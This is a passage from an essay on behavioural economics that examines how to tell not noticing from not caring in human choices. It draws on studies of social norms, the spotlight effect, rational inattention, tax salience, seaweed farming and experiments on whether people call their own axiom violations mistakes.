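To check whether the men claimed to support women's work only because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it, the economists ran a national online survey of about 1,500 men. They asked half of them how many statements on a list they agreed with, without asking which ones. Comparing lists with and without the statement about women let the economists estimate support for it without any individual revealing his view. The estimate was 80 percent, close to the 82 percent who agreed when asked directly. *Perceptions of Norms about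 Working Mothers*, which later surveyed men and women at King Saud University, found much the same underestimate of others' support, but markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects their families.

The Saudi men could have learned the truth by asking around. In another national survey, people who often discussed the subject with male friends and relatives were nearly right about what others thought, while those who rarely did were far off. Asking might have felt risky to a man who thought he was in the minority. But a man who was very good at conforming would have found a discreet way to ask, or would at least have noticed that he could infer little from other people's silence.

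### Overestimating the audience

A conformist also has to judge how closely others are watching. Gilovich, Medvec and Savitsky (2000), in *The Spotlight Effect in Social Judgment*, asked 15 students at Cornell University to put on a T-shirt with a large picture of the singer Barry Manilow, whom few of their fellow students admired. Each student walked briefly into a room where others were filling in a questionnaire, then guessed how many of them could say who was on the shirt. On average, the wearers guessed 46 percent, but only 23 percent could. Students who watched a video guessed much lower than the wearers, so the error came from wearing the shirt and not from a general belief that people are observant.

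The same thing happened with shirts that students were happy to wear. Fifteen other students chose a shirt showing Bob Marley, Jerry Seinfeld or Martin Luther King. They guessed that 48 percent of the observers would know who was on it, but only 8 percent did. In a third study, 193 students discussed the problems of inner cities in small groups. They overestimated how much both their helpful contributions and their offensive remarks had stood out to the others.

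This error can be expensive. Suppose ten people are in the room, and each one who recognises Manilow costs the wearer $2 worth of embarrassment. If she expects 4.6 people to recognise him but on average only 2.3 do, she will pay up to $9.20 to cover the shirt, when covering it is worth $4.60 to her. Gilovich and colleagues' students were better at judging how visible they were compared with others than at judging how visible they were overall. Those who thought that more people had recognised Manilow tended to be right, and those who thought they had dominated the discussion usually had.

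### What follows about wanting to conform

These findings support Armstrong's premise that people conform badly, but some of them also suggest that people want to conform. If the Saudi men had been indifferent to their neighbours' opinions, learning about those opinions probably wouldn't have changed what they did. The effect was just as large when Bursztyn and colleagues looked only at men who had already supported women working, so persuading men that it was acceptable is unlikely to be the main explanation.

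Armstrong's argument shows that adding a value cannot replace describing what people overlook, misjudge and forget. It does not prove that people do not value conformity. The alien draws that inference, and Armstrong brought it up because he thought it was absurd. A man who wants his neighbours' approval but wrongly thinks they oppose women working will behave much like a man who opposes it himself. Only a model that includes the first man's mistaken belief predicts that he will change his mind about the job service when someone corrects him.

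The commenter could accept all of this, since a theory of mind can include errors as well as a taste for conformity.

### Is it worth the trouble to conform better?

The best reply to Armstrong is that thinking takes time and effort, and people may conform about as well as they can, even where a superintelligence would find it easy to do better. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, develop this idea into a general method for explaining how people think. The method builds on a theory that AI researchers devised for designing programs that run on limited hardware.

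Their method compares rules of thumb, or heuristics, that a person's brain could carry out. In simplified notation, the best one is

h* = argmax E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

where u is how much she values the result and the cost is what she could otherwise have done with the time and attention. For example, someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose one of seven gambles might take the second without looking at the rest, because it always pays between $5.50 and $9.75. She may miss a better gamble, but she saves herself the trouble of looking.

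The shopper who keeps going back to the same supplier also saves the time and effort of searching, but Lieder and Griffiths go further by counting the time and effort of thinking about information as well as collecting it. They also assume that evolution and learning have already done most of the work of selecting heuristics, so people don't have to work out which one is best each time, which would itself take a lot of thought.

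The effort of thinking can produce something like the spotlight effect. Suppose a student in the Manilow shirt first assumes that everyone recognised Manilow, and each moment of thought halves the distance between her guess and the true 23 percent. Her guess falls from 100 percent to about 62, then 42, then 33. If each percentage point of error is as bad for her as 1 unit of effort, and each moment of thought takes 15 units, the first two moments are worthwhile because they remove about 38 and 19 points of error. The third would remove only about 10, so she stops at 42 percent, close to the real students' average of 46. There is some evidence that people start high. When Gilovich and colleagues asked 44 students in another embarrassing shirt whether they had considered other numbers before answering, most of those who had considered another number said it was higher.

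The 15 units are only a guess. With the same cost, the model predicts that students wearing shirts they liked would guess 31 percent, but they guessed 48. Perhaps they couldn't know how little attention the observers were paying, or thinking was harder for them. But a modeller who can choose a new cost for each mistake can make any behaviour look efficient, and is again adding whatever the last model left out.

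Lieder and Griffiths want researchers to base these limits on evidence and to accept that people may still fall well short of the model. They say it is too early to know how closely people approach the ideal. In one line of research they describe, people making simple visual judgements gathered more information than was worth their time. They also do not offer the method as a new standard for how people ought to think, although they acknowledge that commentators raised questions about this (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020, *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level*).

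Even if people turn out to be very efficient, the rejoinder supports much of Armstrong's position, because it explains their apparent irrationality by what their minds cannot do, or cannot do without much effort. A list of their values does not contain that information.

In Lieder and Griffiths' most general formula, the cost of thinking is a constraint, like a budget, rather than one of a person's values. The formula compares all the minds that her brain could support and picks the one that leads to the best life, in a world that keeps changing while she deliberates. Thinking is costly only because it uses up time and attention. Lieder and Griffiths subtract a separate cost when they divide a life into single decisions, because each decision takes time and attention from the others. A person may still value what this constraint keeps her from pursuing, just as someone who cannot afford a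 flat in Paris may still want to live there.

But Lieder and Griffiths also mention mental effort as a possible cost, and many people find concentrating unpleasant. Someone who dislikes concentrating will avoid it even on a free afternoon, which is a preference in the ordinary sense. A modeller who has seen only a busy week can reproduce the same choices by putting the cost in either the reward function or the planner.

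For the worker, it may not matter much which is correct. Suppose an assistant works out that she can claim the bonus from home and sign the card, and reminds her at the right moment. The assistant has saved her the thinking, whether it would have taken up her time or just annoyed her, and she is 130 better off. She might still refuse the help because she didn't want anyone, herself included, to plan her friendships for advantage. That would be a value, because she would still hold it however easy the thinking became.

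## How can not noticing be told apart from not caring?

Reminding the worker about her bonus helps her and also tests why she hadn't claimed it. A commenter in the 2022 thread proposed this test but was unsure what the answer would show. If she claims the bonus, she may still have noticed it before and forgotten. If she turns it down, she may want the money but not know how to get it, like someone who hears that a share is underpriced but doesn't know when to sell it.

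Pointing something out also applies pressure. If her manager puts the form on her desk and waits, she may sign it to please him. A line at the bottom of her payslip would put less pressure on her, but she might not read it.

In *Revealed Attentional Interference*, Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026) model such a prompt as getting through to the person only with probability β. Suppose the office reminds 80 of its 100 workers, and 20 workers claim the bonus. If everyone who thought of the bonus would claim it, the reminder got through to at most 20 of the 80, so β is at most 0.25. But if the reminder got through to all 80, at least 60 of them didn't want to claim. To work out how many workers noticed, the observer has to assume something about what they want, and vice versa.

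In the model, a prompt that a person notices can also make them forget whatever they were already considering. If a colleague mentions the $100 form just as the worker is about to file a $300 expenses claim, the worker may file the form and forget the claim. Filing the form doesn't show that she would rather have the $100.

Cheung and colleagues also restate the familiar problem that if an observer may assume anything about attention, every pattern of choices fits every set of preferences. The person may have considered only the option she picked each time. The observer therefore has to rule out some assumptions in advance, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

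### What a withdrawn option can show

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, rule out very little. They assume that if a person hasn't noticed an option, taking it away makes no difference to what she notices. If S is the set of options on offer and Γ(S) is the set she notices, then

Γ(S) = Γ(S without y) whenever y is not in Γ(S)

They also assume that she always picks her favourite among the options she notices. Suppose she picks x, but picks something else when someone withdraws y. What she notices must have changed, so she had noticed y. Since she noticed y and picked x, she prefers x to y.

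Suppose the payroll office pays the bonus as a shopping voucher, a gym pass or a travel card, and offers different combinations in different years. The table shows the worker's choices and two possible explanations.

| On offer | She picks | What she notices, if she likes the travel card best and the gym pass least | What she notices, if she likes the voucher best and the travel card least |
|---|---|---|---|
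| Voucher, gym pass, travel card | Voucher | Voucher, gym pass | All three |
| Voucher, gym pass | Voucher | Both | Both |
| Gym pass, travel card | Gym pass | Gym pass | Both |
| Voucher, travel card | Travel card | Both | Travel card |

Her choices between pairs are circular, which economists would normally call irrational. But when the office drops the gym pass from the full list, she switches from the voucher to the travel card. She must therefore have noticed the gym pass when it was on the list, and she likes it less than the voucher she chose.

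Her choices don't show whether the travel card is her favourite, her least favourite or in between. The commenter's test would help here. The office could offer all three and point out the travel card. If it is her favourite, she should switch to it, and if it is her least favourite, she should keep the voucher.

The method can correct a more obvious reading of people's choices. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that one option is better for a person than another if, when both are available, she sometimes picks the first and never picks the second. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a shopper who only ever visits the first aisle of a supermarket. In a version with cereals, she likes granola best, then muesli, oats and bran. The first aisle holds two products, and bran and oats go there whenever they are in stock. The muesli box is too big to share the aisle with bran,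 and granola goes there only if there is room left.

The shopper never buys muesli when bran is in stock, and she buys bran when those are the only two cereals in the shop. Bernheim and Rangel's rule therefore implies that bran is better for her, which is wrong. With oats, bran, muesli and granola all in stock, she buys oats. When the bran sells out, muesli moves into the first aisle and she buys that. She must have seen the bran when she chose oats, so she must prefer oats to bran. When the oats sell out too, granola moves in and she buys it, so by the same reasoning she must prefer muesli to oats. She must therefore prefer muesli to bran.

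The method works only on people whose choices are inconsistent. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that if a person's choices are perfectly consistent, nobody can tell whether she considers every option or notices only what she picks. The method therefore reveals nothing about a worker who leaves the form alone every year. The assumption about withdrawn options can also fail. On a crowded shelf, a shopper may overlook two cereals, then see one of them when the other sells out and leaves a gap. The observer would wrongly conclude that she had noticed the one that sold out.

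### When looking costs more than it brings

The worker may also have decided not to look. Economists call this *rational inattention*, a theory that goes back to work by Christopher Sims in 2003. *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (2026) explains that because finding things out takes money, time or mental effort, people may sensibly choose to remain partly uninformed. For example, the worker may skip payroll emails because only one in 200 contains an offer. If she misses a $100 bonus this way, her choice shows only that $100 isn't worth reading 200 emails to her, and she might still be delighted to get the bonus.

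This explanation could excuse almost any oversight, so Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, devised a test for it. To pass, a person must make the best use of whatever she has learned and be unable to gain by moving her attention from one task to another. Suppose a clerk checks two equally difficult batches of forms. She earns $10 for each correct decision in the first batch and gets 60 percent right, and she earns $1 for each one in the second and gets 90 percent right. On average, she earns $6.90 for one form from each batch. If she had swapped the attention she gave the two batches, she would have averaged $9.60 for the same effort, so however tiring she finds concentrating, it cannot explain how she divided her attention.

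In simple laboratory tasks, Caplin and Dean's subjects adjusted their attention to the rewards, as the theory requires. An employer could try something similar by announcing that one of next month's emails will contain a $1,000 offer. Workers who had been skipping emails to save effort should start reading them. If they don't, the effort of reading is probably not what stopped them.

Sims's theory assumes, however, that people know roughly what they would gain by looking. Suppose a farmer could earn $300 more by noticing some detail of his work, and noticing it would take effort he values at $10. If he knew this, he would look. But if he thinks there is only a 2 percent chance that the detail matters, looking seems to be worth $6, so he doesn't look and misses a net gain of $290. He will keep missing it, because he can't discover his mistake without looking.

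### Seaweed farmers and pod size

Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, developed this idea into a model and tested it on seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water and harvest them about five weeks later. They had farmed seaweed for 18 years on average. Of 489 farmers, nearly all could state the distance between their lines, but 86 percent could not say how big their pods were, and 87 percent wouldn't guess what size would be best.

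The researchers ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. In some, they sorted the farmer's own pods by size before planting them, and in others they tried a wider range of sizes. The typical farmer in the first group could have earned about 7 percent more by always using the best of the sizes he was already cutting. In the second group, the projected gain was 38 percent. These projections assume, among other things, that seaweed prices stay the same. The farmers had done much better with the spacing of their pods, which they paid attention to. Most already used 15 centimetres, and for 80 percent of those tested this was better than the 20 centimetres that earlier advisers had suggested.

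These farmers are unlikely to have cared about money when they spaced their pods but not when they cut them. The simplest explanation is that they had not thought size mattered. Pod sizes varied enough by accident that the farmers could have compared the results of different sizes every season, but they had not done so.

The farmers helped to plant, weigh and harvest the trial pods, so they saw all the data. Taking part in the trial had no significant effect on its own on the size of the pods they cut afterwards. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table showing which size had earned the most on his own plot, and talked him through it. Two months later, the farmers in the trial had increased their pod size by about 7 grams relative to a control group. The average pod had weighed around 106 grams at the start of the study. The 7-gram estimate is imprecise, but the difference between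 the farmers' response to the trial and their response to the table is fairly clear.

Some farmers may have wanted to please the researchers. Hanna and colleagues think this unlikely, because the control group also received regular visits and the researchers weighed the pods instead of relying on what farmers told them. A farmer could still cut bigger pods out of politeness. But before the trials, only about one in ten farmers had said they would change their methods on the advice of the government or a charity, compared with four in ten who said they would do so because of results on other plots.

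The survey also suggests that researchers can look for failures to notice by asking people about the facts, without changing anything. A worker who decided that the bonus wasn't worth the effort can probably say how much it was, but one who didn't know about it can hardly have weighed it up.

### Shoppers who know about the tax

But people can know a fact without having it in mind at the right moment. In most American shops, the shelf price leaves out sales tax, which the cashier adds at the end. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, asked grocery shoppers which of eight products were taxed, and the typical shopper got seven right. If we test for noticing by asking people about the facts, these shoppers had noticed the tax.

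The researchers then added tags showing the price with tax to about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair accessories in a Californian supermarket. They left the tags up for three weeks. Sales of these products fell by 7.6 percent, compared with other products in the same shop and with the same products in two similar shops. Ordinarily, a 1 percent rise in price reduced sales by 1.59 percent. If shoppers had been ignoring the 7.375 percent tax altogether, the tags should have reduced sales by 1.59 × 7.375, or about 11.7 percent. The actual fall was about 65 percent of this, so the shoppers had been responding to the tax about a third as strongly as to the price.

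Hundreds of new tags might have put people off for some other reason, so Chetty and colleagues also looked at beer sales across American states from 1970 to 2003. States charge an excise tax on beer that is included in the shelf price and a sales tax that isn't. A 1 percent increase in the total price reduced beer consumption by about 0.9 percent if it came from the excise tax, but by 0.2 percent or less if it came from the sales tax. The gap remained three years after a tax change, even though people had had plenty of time to learn about it.

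Chetty and colleagues estimate how much shoppers lose through inattention by assuming that people choose what is best for them when the full price is on the shelf. Their data can't confirm this assumption, though it seems reasonable for a deodorant. Patel's *Left-Digit Bias* (2026) shows how much can depend on a similar assumption. He reanalysed an experiment in which 4,223 Americans stated the highest shelf price they would pay for each of 20 household products, with and without sales tax. Dmitry Taubinsky and Alex Rees-Jones, who ran the experiment, had treated the answers without tax as what the products were worth to people. Patel proposes that some shoppers don't consider anything above a round price, such as $10, even if it is worth more to them.

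Suppose a frying pan is worth $12 to a shopper who won't look at anything priced at $10 or more. Without tax, her limit on the shelf price is $10. With a tax of 8 percent, she could pay a shelf price of up to $11.11 before the total passed $12, so her limit is still $10. She took the tax fully into account, though she seems to have ignored it. With a tax of 24 percent, her limit falls to $9.68, and she no longer buys a pan marked $9.80. An economist who thinks the pan was worth $10 to her will say the tax cost her a gain of 20 cents, but it was worth $12 to her, so she lost $2.20.

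In the experiment, about 13 percent of the answers without tax were whole-dollar amounts. Patel estimates that 41.5 percent of these answers changed at all when the usual local tax applied, and 52.2 percent when the tax was three times as high, though the difference could be due to chance. His model fits these figures, but so does the original interpretation. Some people may also simply have answered in round numbers.

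### What each kind of help assumes

The employees who forgo their employer's pension match stand out among these cases. Choi and colleagues explained the gain to them in a survey, with almost no effect. Part of the reason may be that acting on the information was harder for them. A shopper who saw the full price only had to leave the lipstick on the shelf, and a farmer, who had to cut pods anyway, only had to cut the next ones a little larger. An employee had to find time to change a pension contribution, and nothing happened if she put it off.

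*Frictions or Mental Gaps* (Handel and Schwartzstein, 2018) distinguishes two reasons people don't use information. *Frictions* are the effort of getting and acting on information, including search time, the trouble of switching and rational inattention. *Mental gaps* are mistaken beliefs, or failures to think of something when it matters. The seaweed farmers had a mental gap about pod size, and so did the shoppers who knew about the tax but didn't think of it at the shelf. The pension survey removed most of the effort of finding out about the match. Contributions hardly rose, so that effort was probably not the main obstacle. But the survey left another friction in place, the trouble of changing the contribution.

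Handel and Schwartzstein complain that most of the best-known studies assume one of these explanations and ignore the rest. How much this matters depends on what the research is for. An employer considering enrolling everyone in the pension plan at the full match needs to know whether employees would benefit, but not why they hadn't joined. An employer planning to send out a clearer leaflet does need to know why, because the leaflet will help only people who lacked information.

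### Attention in sales data

Most companies and governments have only records of what people bought. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, proves that for a single product, such records often can't separate attention from taste. Suppose everyone takes a product when it is free, nobody buys it at $10, and the number of buyers falls steadily as the price rises. People may value it at different amounts from nothing to $10, or it may be worth $10 to all of them, but each person stops considering it at a different price. The sales figures would be identical. If the price rises from $4 to $6, one person in five stops buying. In the first case, they lose $1 each on average, because they were paying $4 for something worth about $5 to them. In the second, they lose $6 each, because it was worth $10 to them.

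With more products, researchers can use a symmetry that holds when people consider every option, as Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) do in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* If a $10 rise in the price of insurance plan A sends 50 customers to plan B, a $10 rise in B's price should send 50 customers to A. If it sends only 20, perhaps the first rise prompted A's customers to look around, while many of them never check what B costs. From such differences, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl can calculate how likely people are to consider each option, without asking them.

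*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) extends this kind of inference to single features of a product. Online shops let customers filter by price, size or delivery time, so their records can show how choices change when different features are in view. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) covers options that remind people of other options. Suppose the worker remembers the bonus by herself 30 percent of the time, and seeing a poster about last year's bonus would always remind her of it. If she claims 65 percent of the time once the poster is up, she must be seeing it half the time, because the chance that she neither remembers by herself nor sees the poster is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent.

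This calculation treats every unclaimed bonus as an oversight, because the model assumes that a person who considers the only available option will take it. An observer trying to separate not noticing from not caring doesn't know whether that's true. If the worker sometimes sees the poster and decides that the form isn't worth the trouble, the observer will underestimate how often she sees it. More complex models can relax this assumption, but they need others in its place.

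### Not wanting to know

A person may also fail to notice something because she would rather not know it. Suppose the worker suspects that an email is about a collection for a sick colleague and leaves it unopened. When someone comes to her desk and asks, she gives $20. By the commenter's test, she wanted to give and hadn't noticed the collection. But perhaps she didn't open the email because she knew she would feel obliged to give if she read it.

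In the wrong-number calls described earlier, some of the liberals who hung up before the stranded driver could ask for help may likewise have sensed a request coming and avoided it, though others may only have wanted to get rid of a wrong number. If an experimenter had kept everyone on the line until the driver asked, more people would have helped, but that wouldn't have shown that all of them were glad to hear about it.

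One possible way to detect deliberate ignorance is to offer the information in a form that takes little effort to read. Someone who skips emails only to save time should be happy for an assistant to sum them up in a sentence. If she turns down the summary, and especially if she would pay not to hear it, she probably wants to stay ignorant. The assistant has to make the offer before revealing what the emails say, because afterwards she can no longer choose not to know.

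Masatlioglu and colleagues accept that what people overlook may partly reflect what they want. Their method recovers how someone ranks the options she has noticed, and they say that a policymaker who also wants to respect her inattention needs a more definite idea of what causes it. The worker may prefer giving to refusing once someone has asked her, but like not being asked best of all. If an assistant reads the email aloud to her and she gives the $20, it can't tell from that whether she is grateful for the reminder or wishes she had never heard it.

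## Do people call their own inconsistent choices mistakes?

When the office offered the worker the bonuses two at a time, she picked the voucher over the gym pass, the gym pass over the travel card, and the travel card over the voucher. The assistant could show her the three choices together and ask what she makes of them. If she changes one, it seems fair to call that choice a mistake, but if she keeps all three, perhaps she meant them.

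In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) define a choice that breaks a consistency rule as a mistake if the person would not stick to it once she understood the rule and what it implied for her choices. The person, rather than an economist, therefore judges whether her choice was a mistake. But using this definition still requires the normative assumption that people's later, better-informed choices reflect what they want more faithfully than their first ones. Nielsen and Rehbeck state this assumption openly.

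At a meeting in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais put some hypothetical gambles to Leonard Savage, an American statistician with a theory of rational choice. A well-known version uses 100 numbered tickets. The safe option pays $1 million whichever ticket comes up. The risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the rest. Many people take the safe option. If tickets 12 to 100 instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the risky one. This switch violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*, because in each problem both options pay the same amount on tickets 12 to 100, so those tickets should not affect the choice.

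Savage's own answers broke his principle. He thought about it, changed his mind, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought answers like Savage's first ones were reasonable.

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a similar pair of problems, showed each of them an argument against what they had chosen, and let them choose again. Many still broke the principle. No money depended on the answers, but economists at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. At first 60 people broke the principle, and 32 of them began to follow it after reading Savage's argument. But 33 of the 87 who had followed it began to break it after reading Allais's, so the number breaking it ended at 61. People's judgments of their own choices therefore depended a good deal on which argument they had just read.

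### Choosing a rule, then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck presented no arguments. They showed 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, a series of rules drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, and the decision could affect their earnings.

Six of the rules were standard choice axioms. Six others prescribed the opposite, such as picking C over A after picking A over B and B over C. Hardly anyone could have a good reason to want these opposite rules, so they showed how readily people would accept whatever an experimenter offered. The students accepted the axioms about 85 percent of the time and the opposite rules about 10 percent of the time.

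The students then chose between lotteries taken from earlier studies because people tend to break the axioms on them. Students who had accepted an axiom were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for students who had declined it, a difference that could be chance.

One of the axioms is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Suppose a student can choose from three lotteries:

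- Black, a 20 percent chance of $10
- Grey, a 40 percent chance of $6
- White, a 20 percent chance of $7

She picks Black from Black, Grey and White. Later she sees only Black and Grey, and picks Grey. Under the axiom, removing White, which she did not want anyway, should not change how she ranks the other two. White may have mattered because Black is obviously better than White, and that comparison made Black look more attractive while White was available.

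Nielsen and Rehbeck showed her the two choices next to the rule she had accepted and explained that the choices did not follow the rule. She could change either choice, give up the rule, do both or do nothing. The table shows what students did in such conflicts. Most rows add up to less than 100 percent because a few students made other changes.

| Rule | What it requires | Changed their choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
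|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | If you pick A over B once, always do | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | If two mixed lotteries share a part, swapping that part for another changes nothing | 55% | 0% | 41% |
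| Independence | If you pick A over B, pick a mix of A and C over the same mix of B and C | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Pick A if it gives a better chance than B of beating any given sum | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When students resolved a conflict with an axiom, they usually did so by changing their lottery choices, and Nielsen and Rehbeck count the original choices as mistakes. When they resolved a conflict with one of the opposites, they more often gave up the rule. Still, in a fifth of the conflicts with the opposites, students changed their choices to fit a rule that made little sense. Whether they did so out of obedience or carelessness, the same cause may explain some of the 47 percent.

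The 37 percent are harder to interpret. A student who leaves a conflict standing has said she wants both the rule and the choices that break it. She may just have been tired. In another version of the experiment, which charged students $1 to make their own choice, they accepted more rules and so had more conflicts to review. They left 33 percent of conflicts standing at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last. She may also have failed to understand the explanation. Students left the most conflicts standing for the three rules that involve mixing lotteries, including dominance, which 90 percent of students had accepted.

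### One axiom at a time

Many economists took the 2022 results as evidence that violations of the axioms are mistakes in general. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data separately for each axiom, so that students who had violated an axiom several times did not count for more than the others. They then compared how often students changed their choices to fit an axiom with how often they did so to fit its opposite. The difference was statistically significant only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. Bayle and colleagues conclude that people treat violations of these two axioms as mistakes, and that there is no evidence they do so for the other four.

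That lack of evidence means more for some axioms than for others. Students corrected a larger share of their violations of consistency than of any other axiom, but only 5 percent of students had accepted its opposite, so there was almost nobody to compare them with. Branch independence was tested with only one question. Independence had a much larger sample, because Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested it online with 500 people. These participants changed their choices in 31 percent of conflicts with the axiom and the same share of conflicts with its opposite.

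Bayle and colleagues also ran a new preregistered experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans online. Participants who had accepted and broken the axiom changed their choices to fit it in 21 percent of cases on average, compared with 7 percent for its opposite. This confirms that people treat the axiom differently from a silly rule. But they left about four out of five violations uncorrected, even though this is one of the two axioms with the best support. The students in the laboratory had corrected most of theirs.

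The online participants were also less careful about which rules they accepted. Among them, 78 percent accepted the axiom and 51 percent accepted its opposite, so at least 29 percent accepted both, although the two rules always prescribe different choices. When someone accepts both, it is hard to treat either answer as a considered view of how they want to choose.

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct some violations and not others because some axioms are too complicated for people to see that they have broken them, even with the rule in front of them. Based partly on the work that followed Slovic and Tversky, they also suggest that people who break the independence axiom are rejecting it. People leave their choices unchanged whether they fail to understand an axiom, which is a limitation, or reject it, which is a preference.

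### Reasons to break a rule

People are more likely to defend a choice that violates an axiom if they can see a reason for it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) used lotteries where there is such a reason. In the example below, each column is an event, with its probability at the top.

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
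| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 percent chance of €30. A gives a 42 percent chance of €9 and B only 38 percent, so choosing B violates the dominance rule. But if the last column comes up, someone who picked A gets nothing and knows that B would have paid €30. A person who dreads that kind of regret might sensibly prefer B.

Herweg and colleagues also dropped the 2022 design's opposite rules, which may have made the axioms look good by comparison, and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules. They let all 237 participants in Bonn review all their choices, whether or not there was a conflict. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and following it, and intentional if she ended up declining the axiom and still breaking it. A quarter of the cases fitted one of these descriptions, and about 70 percent of those were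 intentional. Dominance was the only axiom for which mistakes were about as common as intentional violations.

Much of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from which people each team counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck's 2022 experiment offered a review only to people who had accepted an axiom, so it left out those who had disliked the axiom from the start. When Herweg and colleagues also left them out, the intentional share fell from 73 to 43 percent for transitivity and from 45 to 13 percent for dominance.

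Including these people also creates a problem. In about seven out of ten of the cases counted as intentional, the person declined the axiom at the start and never adopted it. They may have rejected it, but they may also have agreed with it and preferred to make their own choices, or stopped paying attention. If they had first accepted the axiom and then done nothing for the same reasons, their case would have counted as unclear.

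People might also break the dominance rule by oversight rather than to avoid regret. Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people the same lotteries as plain lists of sums and probabilities, without the columns. Nobody broke the rule, whereas about half of the other participants had broken it at least once. The plain list hides the reason for regret, but also makes it much easier to see that A is better. Someone who switches to A when she sees the list may therefore have stopped worrying about regret, or may have noticed something she had missed.

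### What people say about their revisions

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell University students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, describing the same investments in several ways. A student might see two 50 percent chances in a row on one screen and a single 25 percent chance on another. If she chose differently, the researchers showed her both screens and asked whether it made sense for her choices to differ or whether they should be the same. If her choices formed a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, they also let her rank the options.

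Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later and repeated the procedure. Over the two sessions, their inconsistencies between screens fell from 22 percent of those possible to 8 percent, and their circles fell from 38 percent to 5 percent. Before making any choices, more than half of them had said they could imagine preferring one pile of prizes to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Yet most of them removed their own circles when they saw them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's students, by contrast, accepted rules in the abstract and then broke them.

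When students explained why they had revised a choice, 46 percent of their explanations were that they had made a mistake when they first chose, and 38 percent were that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the axioms because, they argue, thinking had helped these students understand their preferences better. Both kinds of choice would also be mistakes under Nielsen and Rehbeck's definition, since the students did not stick to them. But a student who says that the questions changed what she wanted has not said that her first choice was wrong. At 20, she may have had no settled preference about retirement lotteries before she spent an hour answering questions about them.

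If the revisions were bringing students closer to preferences they already had, their final choices should have matched across the two sessions better than their first choices did. They matched only slightly better. Among students who faced the same sums of money both times, the match rose from about 73 percent for first choices to about 78 percent for final choices.

Students did not reduce one kind of inconsistency. Some made a different investment decision at 50 depending on whether they had turned down a safe investment at 35, even though the options at 50 were the same. This happened in 14 percent of possible cases both at the start and at the end. It resembles the case of Maurice, for whom staying at home was cowardly only if he could have gone mountaineering. The students may likewise have felt that what they had turned down was part of the outcome. If so, they did not agree on what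 it meant, since about as many became more cautious as became bolder.

### Doubt is not a confession

People can also judge their own choices by saying how confident they are in them. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested whether low confidence is a sign of error. They call a choice *improvable* if a planner who had the same information and knew exactly what the person wanted, but never miscalculated, would choose differently. The term covers more than mistakes. Someone who uses a shortcut because thinking harder isn't worth the trouble makes no mistake, but her choice is still improvable.

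One problem offers a choice between $25 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $30. Another divides both chances by five, so the choice is between a 20 percent chance of $25 and a 16 percent chance of $30. Anyone who takes the $25 in the first problem and the chance of $30 in the second violates the independence axiom. Across all problems of this kind, people chose the safer option 17 percentage points less often when the chances were divided.

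When people were fairly confident, the gap was 19 points. When they reported confidence below 50 out of 100, it was 15 points in the other direction. If low confidence is a sign of error, then choosing as Savage recommended is the error. But the researchers also wrote versions without any risk, in which people compared $25 with 0.8 × $30, which is $24. Taking the smaller sum is plainly wrong, and people's errors produced almost the same pattern, with a gap of 14 points. This suggests that the pattern in the risky problems is an error too.

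Neither result held up well when examined more closely. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they had felt unsure, many meant that the gamble might turn out badly or that the options were nearly equal, not that they had chosen badly. Many people had also thought that the problems without risk were risky, and the similarity largely disappeared among those who had understood them.

Checking directly what people have understood is more reliable, but it misses some errors. Before some of the choices, the researchers had people write down what each ticket would pay. In the problems without risk, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who had written everything down correctly but still took the smaller sum. People can evidently understand their options and still choose badly, so explaining an axiom may not be enough to make them correct a violation.

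### The wish to be consistent

People may also correct choices that were not mistakes, because they want to look consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to rule this out with their opposite rules, and Benjamin and colleagues did so by also asking students to review choices that were already consistent. The students changed only 2 percent of those, compared with 46 percent of the inconsistent ones, so they were not changing choices merely because someone had asked.

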